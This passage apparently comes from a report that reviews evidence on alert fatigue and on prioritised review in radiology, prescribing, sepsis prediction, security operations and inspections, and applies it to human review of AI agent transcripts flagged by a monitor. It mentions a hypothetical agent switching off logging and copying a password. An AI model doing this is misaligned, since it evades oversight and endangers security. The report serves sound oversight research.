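An English trial tested reordering separately from the other effects of AI. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff. An AI system marked abnormalities on every X-ray. On randomly chosen days, it also sent an alert to the worklist so that staff could read the abnormal ones immediately.

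The median time to a report fell from 47 to 34 hours on days with alerts. But the median time to a more detailed CT scan was 53 days with or without alerts, and lung cancer patients were diagnosed after 44 days with alerts and 46 without, a difference well within chance. The cancers were also at similar stages. In UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, Woznitza said "the bottleneck isn't the reporting" and pointed to the later appointments and meetings. Finding a bad transcript a day sooner may achieve equally little if nobody investigates it for weeks.

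The trial also recorded how long patients waited when the AI or the human reader judged the X-ray normal:

| AI result | Human report | Patients with lung cancer | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

These figures combine the days with and without alerts, so they cannot show whether reordering delayed the cancers that the AI missed. Patients waited far longer when the human report was normal, whatever the AI result. Doctors may also diagnose more visible cancers faster for other reasons.

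The 53 patients in the third row had an AI flag that the human report did not support. Most overrides were reasonable, since experts who reviewed disagreements between the AI and the reports found nothing that needed action in about three quarters of cases. A flag could also concern something unrelated to cancer, and Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few definite errors by readers. However, a small number of overrides preceded a long wait for a cancer diagnosis.

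### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial used an AI risk score to decide how many radiologists read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see every score, and for scores of 8 to 10 they also saw marks on suspicious areas.

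*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) says the trial recruited women at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual two readers without AI. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, but the women and the staff who took the X-rays did not.

The trial's results on interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings, were published last. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports how many there were, including those diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The table combines these results with figures that *Augmentation or erosion?* cites from the trial's two earlier papers.

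| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom readers cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women called back for further tests, among the first 80,033 | 2.2% | 2.0% |

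Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. If every mammogram that scored below 10 had exactly one reader, a 44% reduction means about one woman in eight had two readers.

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading led to more interval cancers. Before it began, the researchers decided to accept an increase of up to 20%. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end of that interval was just below the 20% limit, so AI-supported reading met the criterion, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

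Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so many of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early could save lives, or it could lead to treatment for cancers that would never have done harm. The trial did not measure breast cancer deaths or unnecessary diagnoses.

The same caution applies to sensitivity, since finding more cancers at screening would have raised it from 74% to about 78% even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000. Encouragingly, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), though the trial was not designed to test that difference.

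### What produced the MASAI result?

MASAI changed several things at once. The software determined which cases got a second reader, showed the radiologists how risky each case was, and marked suspicious areas on the highest-risk mammograms. Any of these changes could have affected the result, and some may have counteracted others.

The marks could have drawn attention to small cancers that two unaided radiologists would have overlooked. A high score could have made a radiologist look longer at a case, or call a woman back over something doubtful. Having only one reader for most women probably reduced detections somewhat, but the other changes more than made up for this. Radiologists may have read more carefully because they knew no colleague would check their low-scoring cases. The trial's groups differed in all of these ways, so its results cannot show how much each one mattered.

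A trial could separate the effects of the marks, the score and the assignment of readers by adding groups. One group could have two readers who see the marks, another could have two readers who see only the score, and a third could use the score to assign readers without showing it to them. Each group would need many women, because fewer than 1 in 100 has a cancer that screening finds. An AI developer could run the same comparison with fewer cases by planting bad transcripts, because it can choose how many to add.

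MASAI also differs from most review queues for AI transcripts in that a radiologist read every woman's mammograms. Mammograms with low scores got one reader instead of two, whereas low-scoring transcripts usually get none. The trial supports using a score to distribute extra attention among cases that people will read anyway, but not leaving low-scoring cases unread. Justifying the latter would require knowing how many cancers the single readers found among the low-scoring cases.

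### Reversing the order of a million women's mammograms

In England, two radiologists read each screening mammogram, working in batches that usually cover a few dozen women. If readers tire towards the end of a batch and both read it in the same order, the last women get two tired readers. Reversing the order for the second reader would give each woman at least one reader who saw her case early.

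Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested whether reversing the order in which the second reader views mammograms helps find more cancers. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms* was a randomised trial with 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centres. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with the order reversed and 0.87% with the same order, and called back 4.14% and 4.17% of women, respectively. With 95% confidence, reversing the order found at most 4 extra cancers per 10,000 women, or about 5% of the cancers found.

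*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), a later analysis of the trial's data by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, looked directly for effects of tiredness. It reports that readers became faster and raised fewer false alarms as they worked through a batch, with no significant change in the share of cancers they found. Turan's model, by contrast, assumes a steep decline.

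Unlike people searching the web, the mammogram readers had to examine every case, and they could not infer a woman's risk from her position in the batch. The trial is good evidence that position alone matters little when trained people must read a short list in full. It did not test whether they would read less carefully near the bottom of a list sorted by risk, where they would expect to find nothing. Reading mammograms for an hour may also be less tiring than reading long transcripts for a day.

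Order could still help if it made each case easier to compare with the last. In *Enhancing Radiologist Reading Performance by Ordering Screening Mammograms*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2024) had 13 radiologists read the same 150 women's mammograms in three orders: random, from least to most dense breast tissue, and grouped by AI so that similar-looking mammograms were together. Dense tissue appears white on a mammogram, as tumours do, and the two non-random orders were meant to let radiologists' eyes adapt to a steady background.

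Ordering by density cut the average reading time from 27.9 to 24.3 seconds. It also raised accuracy slightly, from 0.92 to 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Radiologists found 81% of the cancers in either order. The AI grouping brought no clear improvement, so grouping similar cases does not always help. Half of the women in the experiment had cancer, so the gain might be different in ordinary screening. Still, a 13% saving in time would let reviewers read more transcripts, and a developer could easily test whether grouping them by task or type of flag has this effect.

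### A line at 1,500 grams

Nearly identical cases on either side of a cut-off get very different treatment. Doctors classify babies who weigh less than 1,500 grams as having very low birth weight, and these babies often get extra care. A baby of 1,490 grams is hardly more fragile than one of 1,510, so if their chances of survival differ sharply, the extra care is a likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity.

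*Estimating Marginal Returns to Medical Care* (Almond, Doyle and colleagues, 2010) used American birth records to compare babies born just above and just below 1,500 grams. Heavier babies generally have better chances of survival, but about 5.5% of those just above the line died within a year, and the rate was about one percentage point lower just below it. Hospital bills averaged about $40,000 just above the line and were about $4,000 higher just below it, which fits the explanation that the lighter babies received more care.

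Barreca, Guldi and colleagues (2011) disputed the estimate in *Saving Babies?*. Many hospitals round birth weights, so unusually many babies are recorded at exactly 1,500 grams. These babies were more likely to die than babies slightly heavier or lighter, perhaps because hospitals that round weights also differ in their patients or care. Since 1,500 grams counts as above the line, these babies raised the death rate on that side. When Barreca and colleagues left out babies at or very near 1,500 grams, the estimated benefit of falling below the line shrank considerably.

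In a reply the same year, Almond and colleagues accepted that the estimate falls without those babies but argued that it remains large. The benefit was concentrated in hospitals with less advanced newborn care, where it was about the same with or without those babies. Bharadwaj, Løken and Neilson (2013), in *Early Life Health Interventions and Academic Achievement*, used records from Chile and Norway and found that babies who received extra care because they fell below the line had lower mortality and later did better at school. Extra care near the line probably saves lives, though the size of the benefit in the United States is uncertain.

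A developer could use a monitor's cut-off in the same way. If reviewers read transcripts that score 7 or more, those scoring 7.1 and 6.9 should be almost equally suspicious, so the developer could compare what happens afterwards, such as whether the same agent repeats the behaviour. It would have to check outcomes for the unreviewed transcripts too, and the result would apply only to scores near 7.

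The developer would also face the problem that Barreca and colleagues found. If a monitor's whole-number scores are averaged over several readings, many transcripts will score exactly 7.0 because every reading gave a 7. Those transcripts may be simpler or shorter than the ones that average 6.9 or 7.1, so a difference at the cutoff could come from the kind of transcript that scores 7.0 rather than from the review.

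## Records of alert systems in daily use

When a doctor prescribes a drug by computer, software can check it against the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies and show an alert if it finds a conflict. The doctor can then cancel the order or override the alert. Hospitals log both the alerts and the responses, so researchers can study how people respond to thousands of alerts over years of ordinary work, whereas laboratory studies of false alarms last hours at most.

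### Why an override rate says little by itself

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of alerts about potentially dangerous drug combinations. Doctors and other staff overrode 79.8% of the alerts on average, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

Many of those overrides were probably right. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. For the others, the doctor was already dealing with the problem or the alert did not matter for that patient, so overriding 91% of the alerts would have been correct. The study looked at drugs that patients were already taking, so the share worth acting on may be higher for new prescriptions.

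In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight and colleagues (2013) examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary care providers who overrode alerts most often. The researchers considered 68% of the overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

Other studies differ widely on how often overrides are wrong, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found figures from 3.2% to over 90%. This may be partly because the figure depends on the quality of the alerts as well as on how careful people are. For example, three equally careful reviewers could each escalate 10 of 110 flagged transcripts, yet differ in how many of their 100 dismissals were wrong because their alerts differed in quality.

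| Reviewer | Bad transcripts among the 110 | Override rate | Share of overrides that are wrong | Bad transcripts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 10 | 91% | 0% | 10 of 10 |
| Picks at random | 10 | 91% | 9% | About 1 of 10 |
| Picks at random | 55 | 91% | 50% | About 5 of 55 |

All three reviewers have the same override rate. The two who pick at random are equally careless, but one makes far more wrong overrides because more of that reviewer's flagged transcripts were bad. The last column gives a fairer comparison, because the careful reviewer escalated every bad transcript and the other two each escalated only about a tenth of theirs. Someone has to find out which transcripts were bad to fill in that column.

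Override rates also depend on how researchers count, because a doctor may dismiss a warning and then lower the dose an hour later. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, found three studies that had measured acceptance in two ways. Doctors accepted 18%, 26% and 40% of alerts when researchers counted only clicks in the warning window, and 47%, 41% and 66% when they also counted later changes to the prescription. The second method may count changes that the doctor would have made anyway.

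The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts are not much help. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that the most common ones are phrases such as "Will monitor". Hussain and colleagues cite Slight's finding that monitoring took place in only 36% of the cases where the doctor had said it would. An AI developer could similarly check how often reviewers follow up on flags they close with a promise to do so.

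### Measuring alert fatigue

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for a definition precise enough to show whether alert fatigue was present. They found only one, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Only three of the reviews reported how many overrides were right or wrong.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a lasting, statistically significant fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences. Nobody has yet tested the proposal. It would also miss a team that paid little attention from the first day, because that team's baseline would already be low.

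Ray and colleagues describe a study in which alerts about drug interactions had the highest rate of wrong overrides but not the highest rate of overrides. If staff had been dismissing everything out of fatigue, they should have overridden all types of alert about equally often. They may instead have underestimated the danger of drug interactions, in which case a clearer explanation of how severe the danger is would help more than fewer alerts.

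Even a steady rise in overrides does not necessarily show fatigue. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) examined 342,338 alerts at two Boston hospitals from 2004 to 2013. The override rate rose over the decade and reached 89.7% in the last year. Fatigue could explain the rise, but 38% of the recorded reactions were side effects, such as an upset stomach, that do not involve the immune system. A doctor may reasonably prescribe an opioid to someone who once felt sick after taking one.

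Asking staff how tired they are of alerts can also be misleading. Some hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that useless alerts tired them less because they had stopped relying on them. Similarly, a survey of transcript reviewers could find the least fatigue among those who had stopped reading the transcripts.

### More reminders, fewer accepted

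*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Each year, a typical clinician received about 1,000 drug warnings and more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings and roughly a fifth of the reminders.

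Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for the overrides. One was overload, in which people receive too much information to pick out what matters. The other was desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the more often they see it.

The results fit overload better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, which would lower an acceptance rate of 20% to 14%. About a quarter of reminders had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year, and each rise of five percentage points in this share was associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

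There was little sign of desensitisation. Of six newly introduced reminders, only the one for flu vaccination had acceptance that peaked early and then dropped, and by late in the season more patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. However, Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

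These comparisons are between clinicians, so they do not establish that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance. Clinicians who received more reminders may have had more complicated patients. Low acceptance could also have led to more reminders and more repeats, since the software may well show an ignored reminder again at the next visit. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which is hard to explain by overload.

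Ancker and colleagues cite a smaller study of alerts about interactions with warfarin, a blood thinner. It comes closer to measuring fatigue, because experts judged whether each override was right. The only factor linked to wrong overrides was the number of less important alerts that appeared at the same time.

Repeated alerts are also likely in transcript review, where a monitor may flag an agent every night for switching off logging in the same job. In Ancker and colleagues' data, clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% for those who accepted it the first time. A reviewer who clears the tenth flag without reading it saves time if nothing has changed, but would miss a run in which the agent also copied a password.

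### Turning off the milder alerts

A hospital in Baltimore tried showing fewer alerts. In January 2014, it stopped warning of "intermediate" drug interactions and kept only the warnings of "severe" ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after the change. The share of drug orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. The table covers orders that triggered exactly one alert, because when there were several, any of them could have prompted the response.

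| Type of alert | Number before | Accepted before | Number after | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 2.1% | 4,461 | 3.9% |
| Duplicate drug | 18,544 | 7.7% | 23,290 | 7.7% |
| Allergy | 2,274 | 21.4% | 2,199 | 17.9% |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but staff may have been no more attentive than before. The hospital had removed the alerts that people were probably most likely to override, which would raise the overall rate. If staff had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, the figures would look almost exactly as they do.

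Duplicate and allergy alerts are a better test of attention, because the hospital did not change the rules for showing them. Staff accepted the same share of duplicate alerts as before and a slightly smaller share of allergy alerts. This is evidence against the idea that removing weak alerts makes people more attentive to the remaining ones. However, about one order in six still triggered an alert, which may have been too many for staff to notice the change. The mix of orders with a single alert also changed somewhat, because many duplicate alerts had previously appeared alongside an intermediate interaction alert.

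The number of interaction alerts that staff accepted fell from 398 to 175. Each acceptance cancelled an order, but the study did not measure how many cancellations protected a patient. A developer who raises a monitor's cut-off should check how many bad transcripts reviewers catch, because that number can fall even when the share of flags they escalate rises.

### Severity tiers and other redesigns

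A hospital can make severe alerts look different from milder ones instead of removing the milder ones. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared a hospital that did this with one that did not. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, staff at the first hospital accepted 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the second.

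A rate of exactly 100% is a reason for caution, because some systems use "hard stops", which prevent a doctor from continuing with an order or make doing so very difficult. If the most severe tier worked this way, the result would reflect the software's design rather than the doctors' attention. The two hospitals could also have differed in other ways. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts Paterno and colleagues' result with a study of outpatients, in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than milder ones.

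Hussain and colleagues compared several alert redesigns, excluding hard stops, using 22 studies that counted later changes to prescriptions as well as clicks. Doctors accepted 39% of the advice from pop-up windows that interrupted them and 62% of the advice that came in other ways. Sending alerts to pharmacists, who could then advise the doctor, was the only redesign that appeared to help. Severity tiers, buttons for common corrections and a requirement to give a reason for overriding did not appear to raise acceptance.

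The comparison is rough because only seven of the 22 studies used an alternative to pop-ups, and four of those involved pharmacists. Hussain and colleagues suggest that pharmacists may have been more polite than a pop-up, and that they filtered out irrelevant alerts. The filtering alone could explain the whole improvement, since doctors who receive better advice should accept more of it even if they are no more attentive.

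A developer could copy this arrangement by having an engineer who knows the system check each flag before it goes to a safety reviewer. The engineer would know whether switching off a log was routine. But someone still has to read every flag, and the doctors' acceptance rates cannot show whether the pharmacists grew tired of reading alerts.

### A sepsis model and its cut-off

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of American hospitals use a model from the medical records software company Epic to score each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, with an alert whenever the score reached 6.

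| | Stays with sepsis | Stays without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model's recall, or sensitivity, was 33%, and its precision was 12%. Most of the correct alerts also gave doctors little new information. Only 183 of the 843 patients correctly flagged had not received antibiotics promptly, so about one in 38 of all alerted patients had sepsis that doctors had been slow to treat.

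The workload depends heavily on how often doctors respond to alerts. If they checked each patient only once, after the first alert, they would check about 8 patients for each case of sepsis. If they checked again every time the score was high, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would evaluate 109 patients for each case, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports. The same choice, between counting transcripts and counting flags, arises with an AI monitor that scores a long transcript at many points.

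Epic replied that the test had used a low cut-off, which would produce more false alarms. It also pointed to a hospital system in South Carolina where use of the model was associated with lower mortality among sepsis patients. A higher cut-off would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed even more cases than the two thirds it already missed. The underlying problem was that the scores did not distinguish well between patients with and without sepsis.

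Epic has since released a better version of its sepsis prediction model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each health system, they found the cut-off that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Cut-off, out of 100 | Precision, counting each visit once | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours |
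|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The new version of the sepsis model did better than the old one everywhere, but between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The right cut-off also varied greatly between health systems, even though each had adjusted the model to its own patients. A cut-off of 35 would have suited MetroHealth but missed many more cases in Michigan. An AI developer should therefore expect to set a monitor's cut-off separately for different kinds of agent or task.

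Silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours would have greatly reduced the number of alerts, but Wong and colleagues note that it cannot make them more accurate. The true precision may be lower than the table shows. The test counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and laboratory cultures, so when an alert prompted a doctor to treat a patient, the treatment could help the alert count as correct. A monitor's measured precision would be inflated in the same way if its developer counted a transcript as bad whenever a reviewer escalated it.

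### Security analysts

Companies use software to watch their networks for intruders, and analysts in security operations centres sort through the alarms. Of the jobs covered here, theirs is probably the most like reviewing AI transcripts. The analysts read records of mostly innocent computer activity, and a real intruder may be trying to look innocent too.

The false alarm rates that security analysts face can be very high. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) is a qualitative study of how analysts regard the alarms they receive, so the figure in its title is not an estimate for the whole industry. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that alarms analysts can interpret would reduce burnout and help them react promptly.

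In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed people who worked in security operations centres and found that managers and analysts disagreed about what was going wrong. They argued that false alarms did not significantly affect how the centres operated. Interviews cannot settle whether that is true, because an analyst who wrongly dismissed a real attack may never have found out.

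In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), twelve employees of one centre judged whether real alarms from their own workplace showed true security problems, and explained their decisions. They were right 83% of the time but rarely gave a correct justification.

The figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 people, and someone who dismissed every alarm would match it if 83% of the alarms were false. The weak explanations may matter more, because analysts could be recognising familiar false alarms from experience without being able to say how. Relying on recognition would work well on most days but fail when a new attack resembled a familiar false alarm. A developer could also learn little from reviewers' written reasons about whether their verdicts were sound.

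Records of which alarms led analysts to real attacks would be stronger evidence, but companies seldom share them because they are so sensitive.

### Controllers who kept responding

Air traffic controllers receive an alert when two aircraft are on course to come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar records to examine 497 of these alerts at five American control centres and found that 47% were false. Controllers at the centres with the most false alerts did not miss more true alerts or respond to them later, and aircraft there did not come too close more often. This suggests that false alerts had not taught controllers to ignore the system.

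Five centres is a small sample for this kind of comparison. A false alert rate of 47% is also low compared with the rates for drug alerts or network alarms, and much higher rates occur in aviation too. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in one West African airspace to be false.

*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at American en-route centres were nuisances, along with 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. The estimates depended partly on whether controllers responded, so an important alert that a controller wrongly ignored could have counted as a nuisance.

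Other evidence from aviation shows that false alerts can do harm. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots in a simulated flying task complied with alerts less often as false alerts became more common. Hussain and colleagues cite a 1997 plane crash before which control tower staff had disabled a low-altitude alarm because it gave so many false warnings.

The controllers in Wickens and colleagues' study probably coped well because they did not depend on the alerts. They were already watching the aircraft on radar and often acted before the alert appeared. Engineers who work with an AI agent every day may likewise notice odd behaviour without a flag. A reviewer who sees only flagged transcripts has no such independent view, and can judge whether a flag is false only by reading the transcript.

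## Inspectors and case workers who were given scores or ranked lists

Restaurant inspectors know their neighbourhoods and child-welfare workers can look up a family's history, so both can judge a case without relying on a score. Like transcript reviewers, they look for problems and usually have too little time to check everything, which makes them a closer comparison than people searching the web. However, their records show only what they found where they chose to look.

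### Boston's restaurant inspectors

Boston's 20 to 30 health inspectors are supposed to visit every restaurant at least twice a year, but before 2016 they reached only about 40%. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a pilot meant to help inspectors choose which restaurants to visit. An earlier draft of the paper (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) gives the details.

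For four periods of about two weeks in early 2016, the city collected three rankings of the restaurants in each inspector's area. Inspectors ranked the restaurants in the order they planned to visit them. A simple algorithm ranked them by their average number of past violations, and a more complex one also used data from the review site Yelp. The city shuffled the top restaurants from each ranking into a single list and asked inspectors to work down it. The city told inspectors that its data team had added restaurants to their choices, but did not mention algorithms.

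The table covers restaurants in the top 20 of at least one ranking. Each violation counts for 1, 2 or 5 points, depending on how dangerous it is.

| Ranked in the top 20 by | Restaurants | Share inspected | Average points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Complex algorithm only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| More than one ranking | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

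The restaurants the algorithms picked had far more violations than the ones inspectors picked, but inspectors were only half as likely to visit them. Better predictions therefore did little to improve the inspections. The city shuffled the lists, so a restaurant's position cannot explain why inspectors preferred their own picks. The two algorithms did about equally well, but only 57 of their picks were inspected, so the true difference could be as large as four points in either direction.

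When inspectors skipped restaurants on the lists, the reason they gave most often was that the lists ignored travel distance. But Glaeser and colleagues found that inspectors often skipped an algorithm-recommended restaurant that was closer than the one they visited next. They also didn't clearly favour restaurants that were more overdue for inspection, more popular or more likely to have serious violations. They may have been following rules of thumb, such as assuming that older restaurants are dirtier. The restaurants that only inspectors ranked highly were 7.3 years old on average, compared with 3.2 years for the simple algorithm's choices and 1.7 for the complex one's.

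In the published version, Kim and colleagues accept that inspectors departed from the lists partly to serve the department's other aims, but find that they did not do substantially better on those aims overall. But some aims are hard to measure. A first draft, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019), reports that the algorithms were more likely to select restaurants serving ethnic cuisine, and that some inspection departments worry about such targeting. An inspector could reasonably think a list unfair even if following it uncovered more violations.

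The city eventually dropped the programme. At another department that Glaeser and colleagues interviewed, 39% of the 36 inspectors had never used the algorithm's recommendations. A developer that lets reviewers choose from a ranked queue should therefore check which transcripts they open.

### The restaurants nobody visited

The pilot probably overstates how good the algorithms were, because inspectors visited only 57 of the 205 restaurants that only an algorithm had ranked highly. If they chose the ones they already suspected, the other 148 may have been much cleaner. If those 148 would have averaged about 5 points, the algorithms' restaurants as a whole would have been no dirtier than the inspectors', assuming that the unvisited restaurants on the inspectors' own lists resembled the visited ones.

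Glaeser and colleagues checked whether inspectors had favoured the restaurants nearest the top of the algorithms' rankings, and found no sign of it. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check could not detect choices based on information the algorithms did not have, such as a recent change of owner. As in the bail example, the decisions the researchers want to judge also determine which outcomes are missing.

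The pilot also had no comparison group of inspectors who worked without the new lists. Its results can show which restaurants each ranking favoured, but not how many violations inspectors would have missed without the lists. Recorded violations are an imperfect measure of how dirty a restaurant is, since a restaurant may have a bad history because a strict inspector visited it.

### Radiologists who chose their next case

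Choosing what to read next also takes time. Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, used records of 2.4 million scans from a company whose system randomly assigned scans to radiologists' queues. Radiologists tended to group similar scans and to pick those they expected to finish quickly, and did so more as they gained experience. Quartz's *Giving employees flexibility is all the rage* reports figures from a working-paper version of the study. The company expected radiologists to read scans in the order assigned, but they departed from it more than 42% of the time and took 13% longer per scan when they did.

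A radiologist may skip ahead when the next scan looks hard, so simply comparing reading times could mislead. Because the queues are random, they sometimes happen to contain a scan that looks quicker than the one at the front, or that resembles the one the radiologist has just read, and radiologists skip ahead more often then. If these coincidences affect reading times only by making radiologists more likely to skip ahead, researchers can use them to estimate how much time skipping adds.

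In further analyses, Ibanez and colleagues estimated that skipping ahead added roughly 5% to 11% to the reading time of a radiologist with little experience. The increase was smaller for more experienced radiologists, and about 4 percentage points larger when the radiologist picked the scan that looked quickest to read.

Radiologists worked faster when similar scans happened to follow one another in the assigned order, but when they grouped the scans themselves, they lost more time than they saved. They may have spent the extra time searching the queue, though the study did not establish this. Software that grouped similar transcripts for reviewers might save them time compared with doing it themselves. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether radiologists read scans more accurately in an order they had chosen.

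Letting people choose their own cases can also leave urgent ones waiting. Medical Xpress (2023) describes another study, of radiologists who worked from home and chose scans from a shared pool. They often took lower-priority scans that paid well for the effort, so higher-priority scans waited longer. Similarly, if a developer judged reviewers by how many flags they closed, they might always leave the longest and most confusing transcripts until last.

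### Late visits and bad restaurants

Even when inspectors do not choose their next case, the order of cases may affect what they report. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) analysed thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cited more violations at an establishment if the previous one they inspected had been in poor or worsening condition.

The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* reports that the inspectors also cited 3.2% fewer violations with each new inspection of the day, so an inspector's fourth visit would produce about 9% fewer citations than the first. Visits that might prolong the inspector's shift produced 5.1% fewer citations.

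These figures come from ordinary inspection schedules, not an experiment, so the inspectors' behaviour may not explain the whole pattern. Kitchens may be cleaner at some hours than others. Inspectors also often visit neighbouring restaurants one after another, and neighbours can share a problem such as rats. Statistical controls can reduce these problems but cannot eliminate them.

The carry-over from one restaurant to the next fits the rare-target effect better than it fits the shift in standards that Scholer and colleagues found among people rating documents. An inspector who has just found mouse droppings may search the next restaurant more carefully.

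If reviewers behave like food inspectors, sorting a queue by score would make them less likely to report problems in low-scoring transcripts, because they would read those transcripts late in the shift and straight after a run of mild cases. However, the fall in citations is fairly small, and the breast-screening trial found no significant fall in the share of cancers that readers detected as they worked through a batch. A batch of mammograms takes much less time than a day of inspections, and inspectors, unlike mammogram readers, have to face annoyed restaurant owners when they report problems.

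Small changes in strictness can also affect later rankings. If Boston's inspectors, too, were less strict late in the day, a restaurant they usually visited then would have a slightly better record than it deserved, and the simple algorithm would rank it too low.

### A fault in a child-welfare score

When someone phones the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that uses public records to score each case from 1 to 20. The score reflects the risk that a child will be reported again or removed from home. If the removal score reaches 18, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, although a worker can still close it with a supervisor's approval.

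The county later discovered that faulty database queries had been returning zeros for parts of some families' histories. Some of the scores workers had seen were wrong, although most were correct or nearly so. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with recalculated ones, using records of 11,802 hotline referrals.

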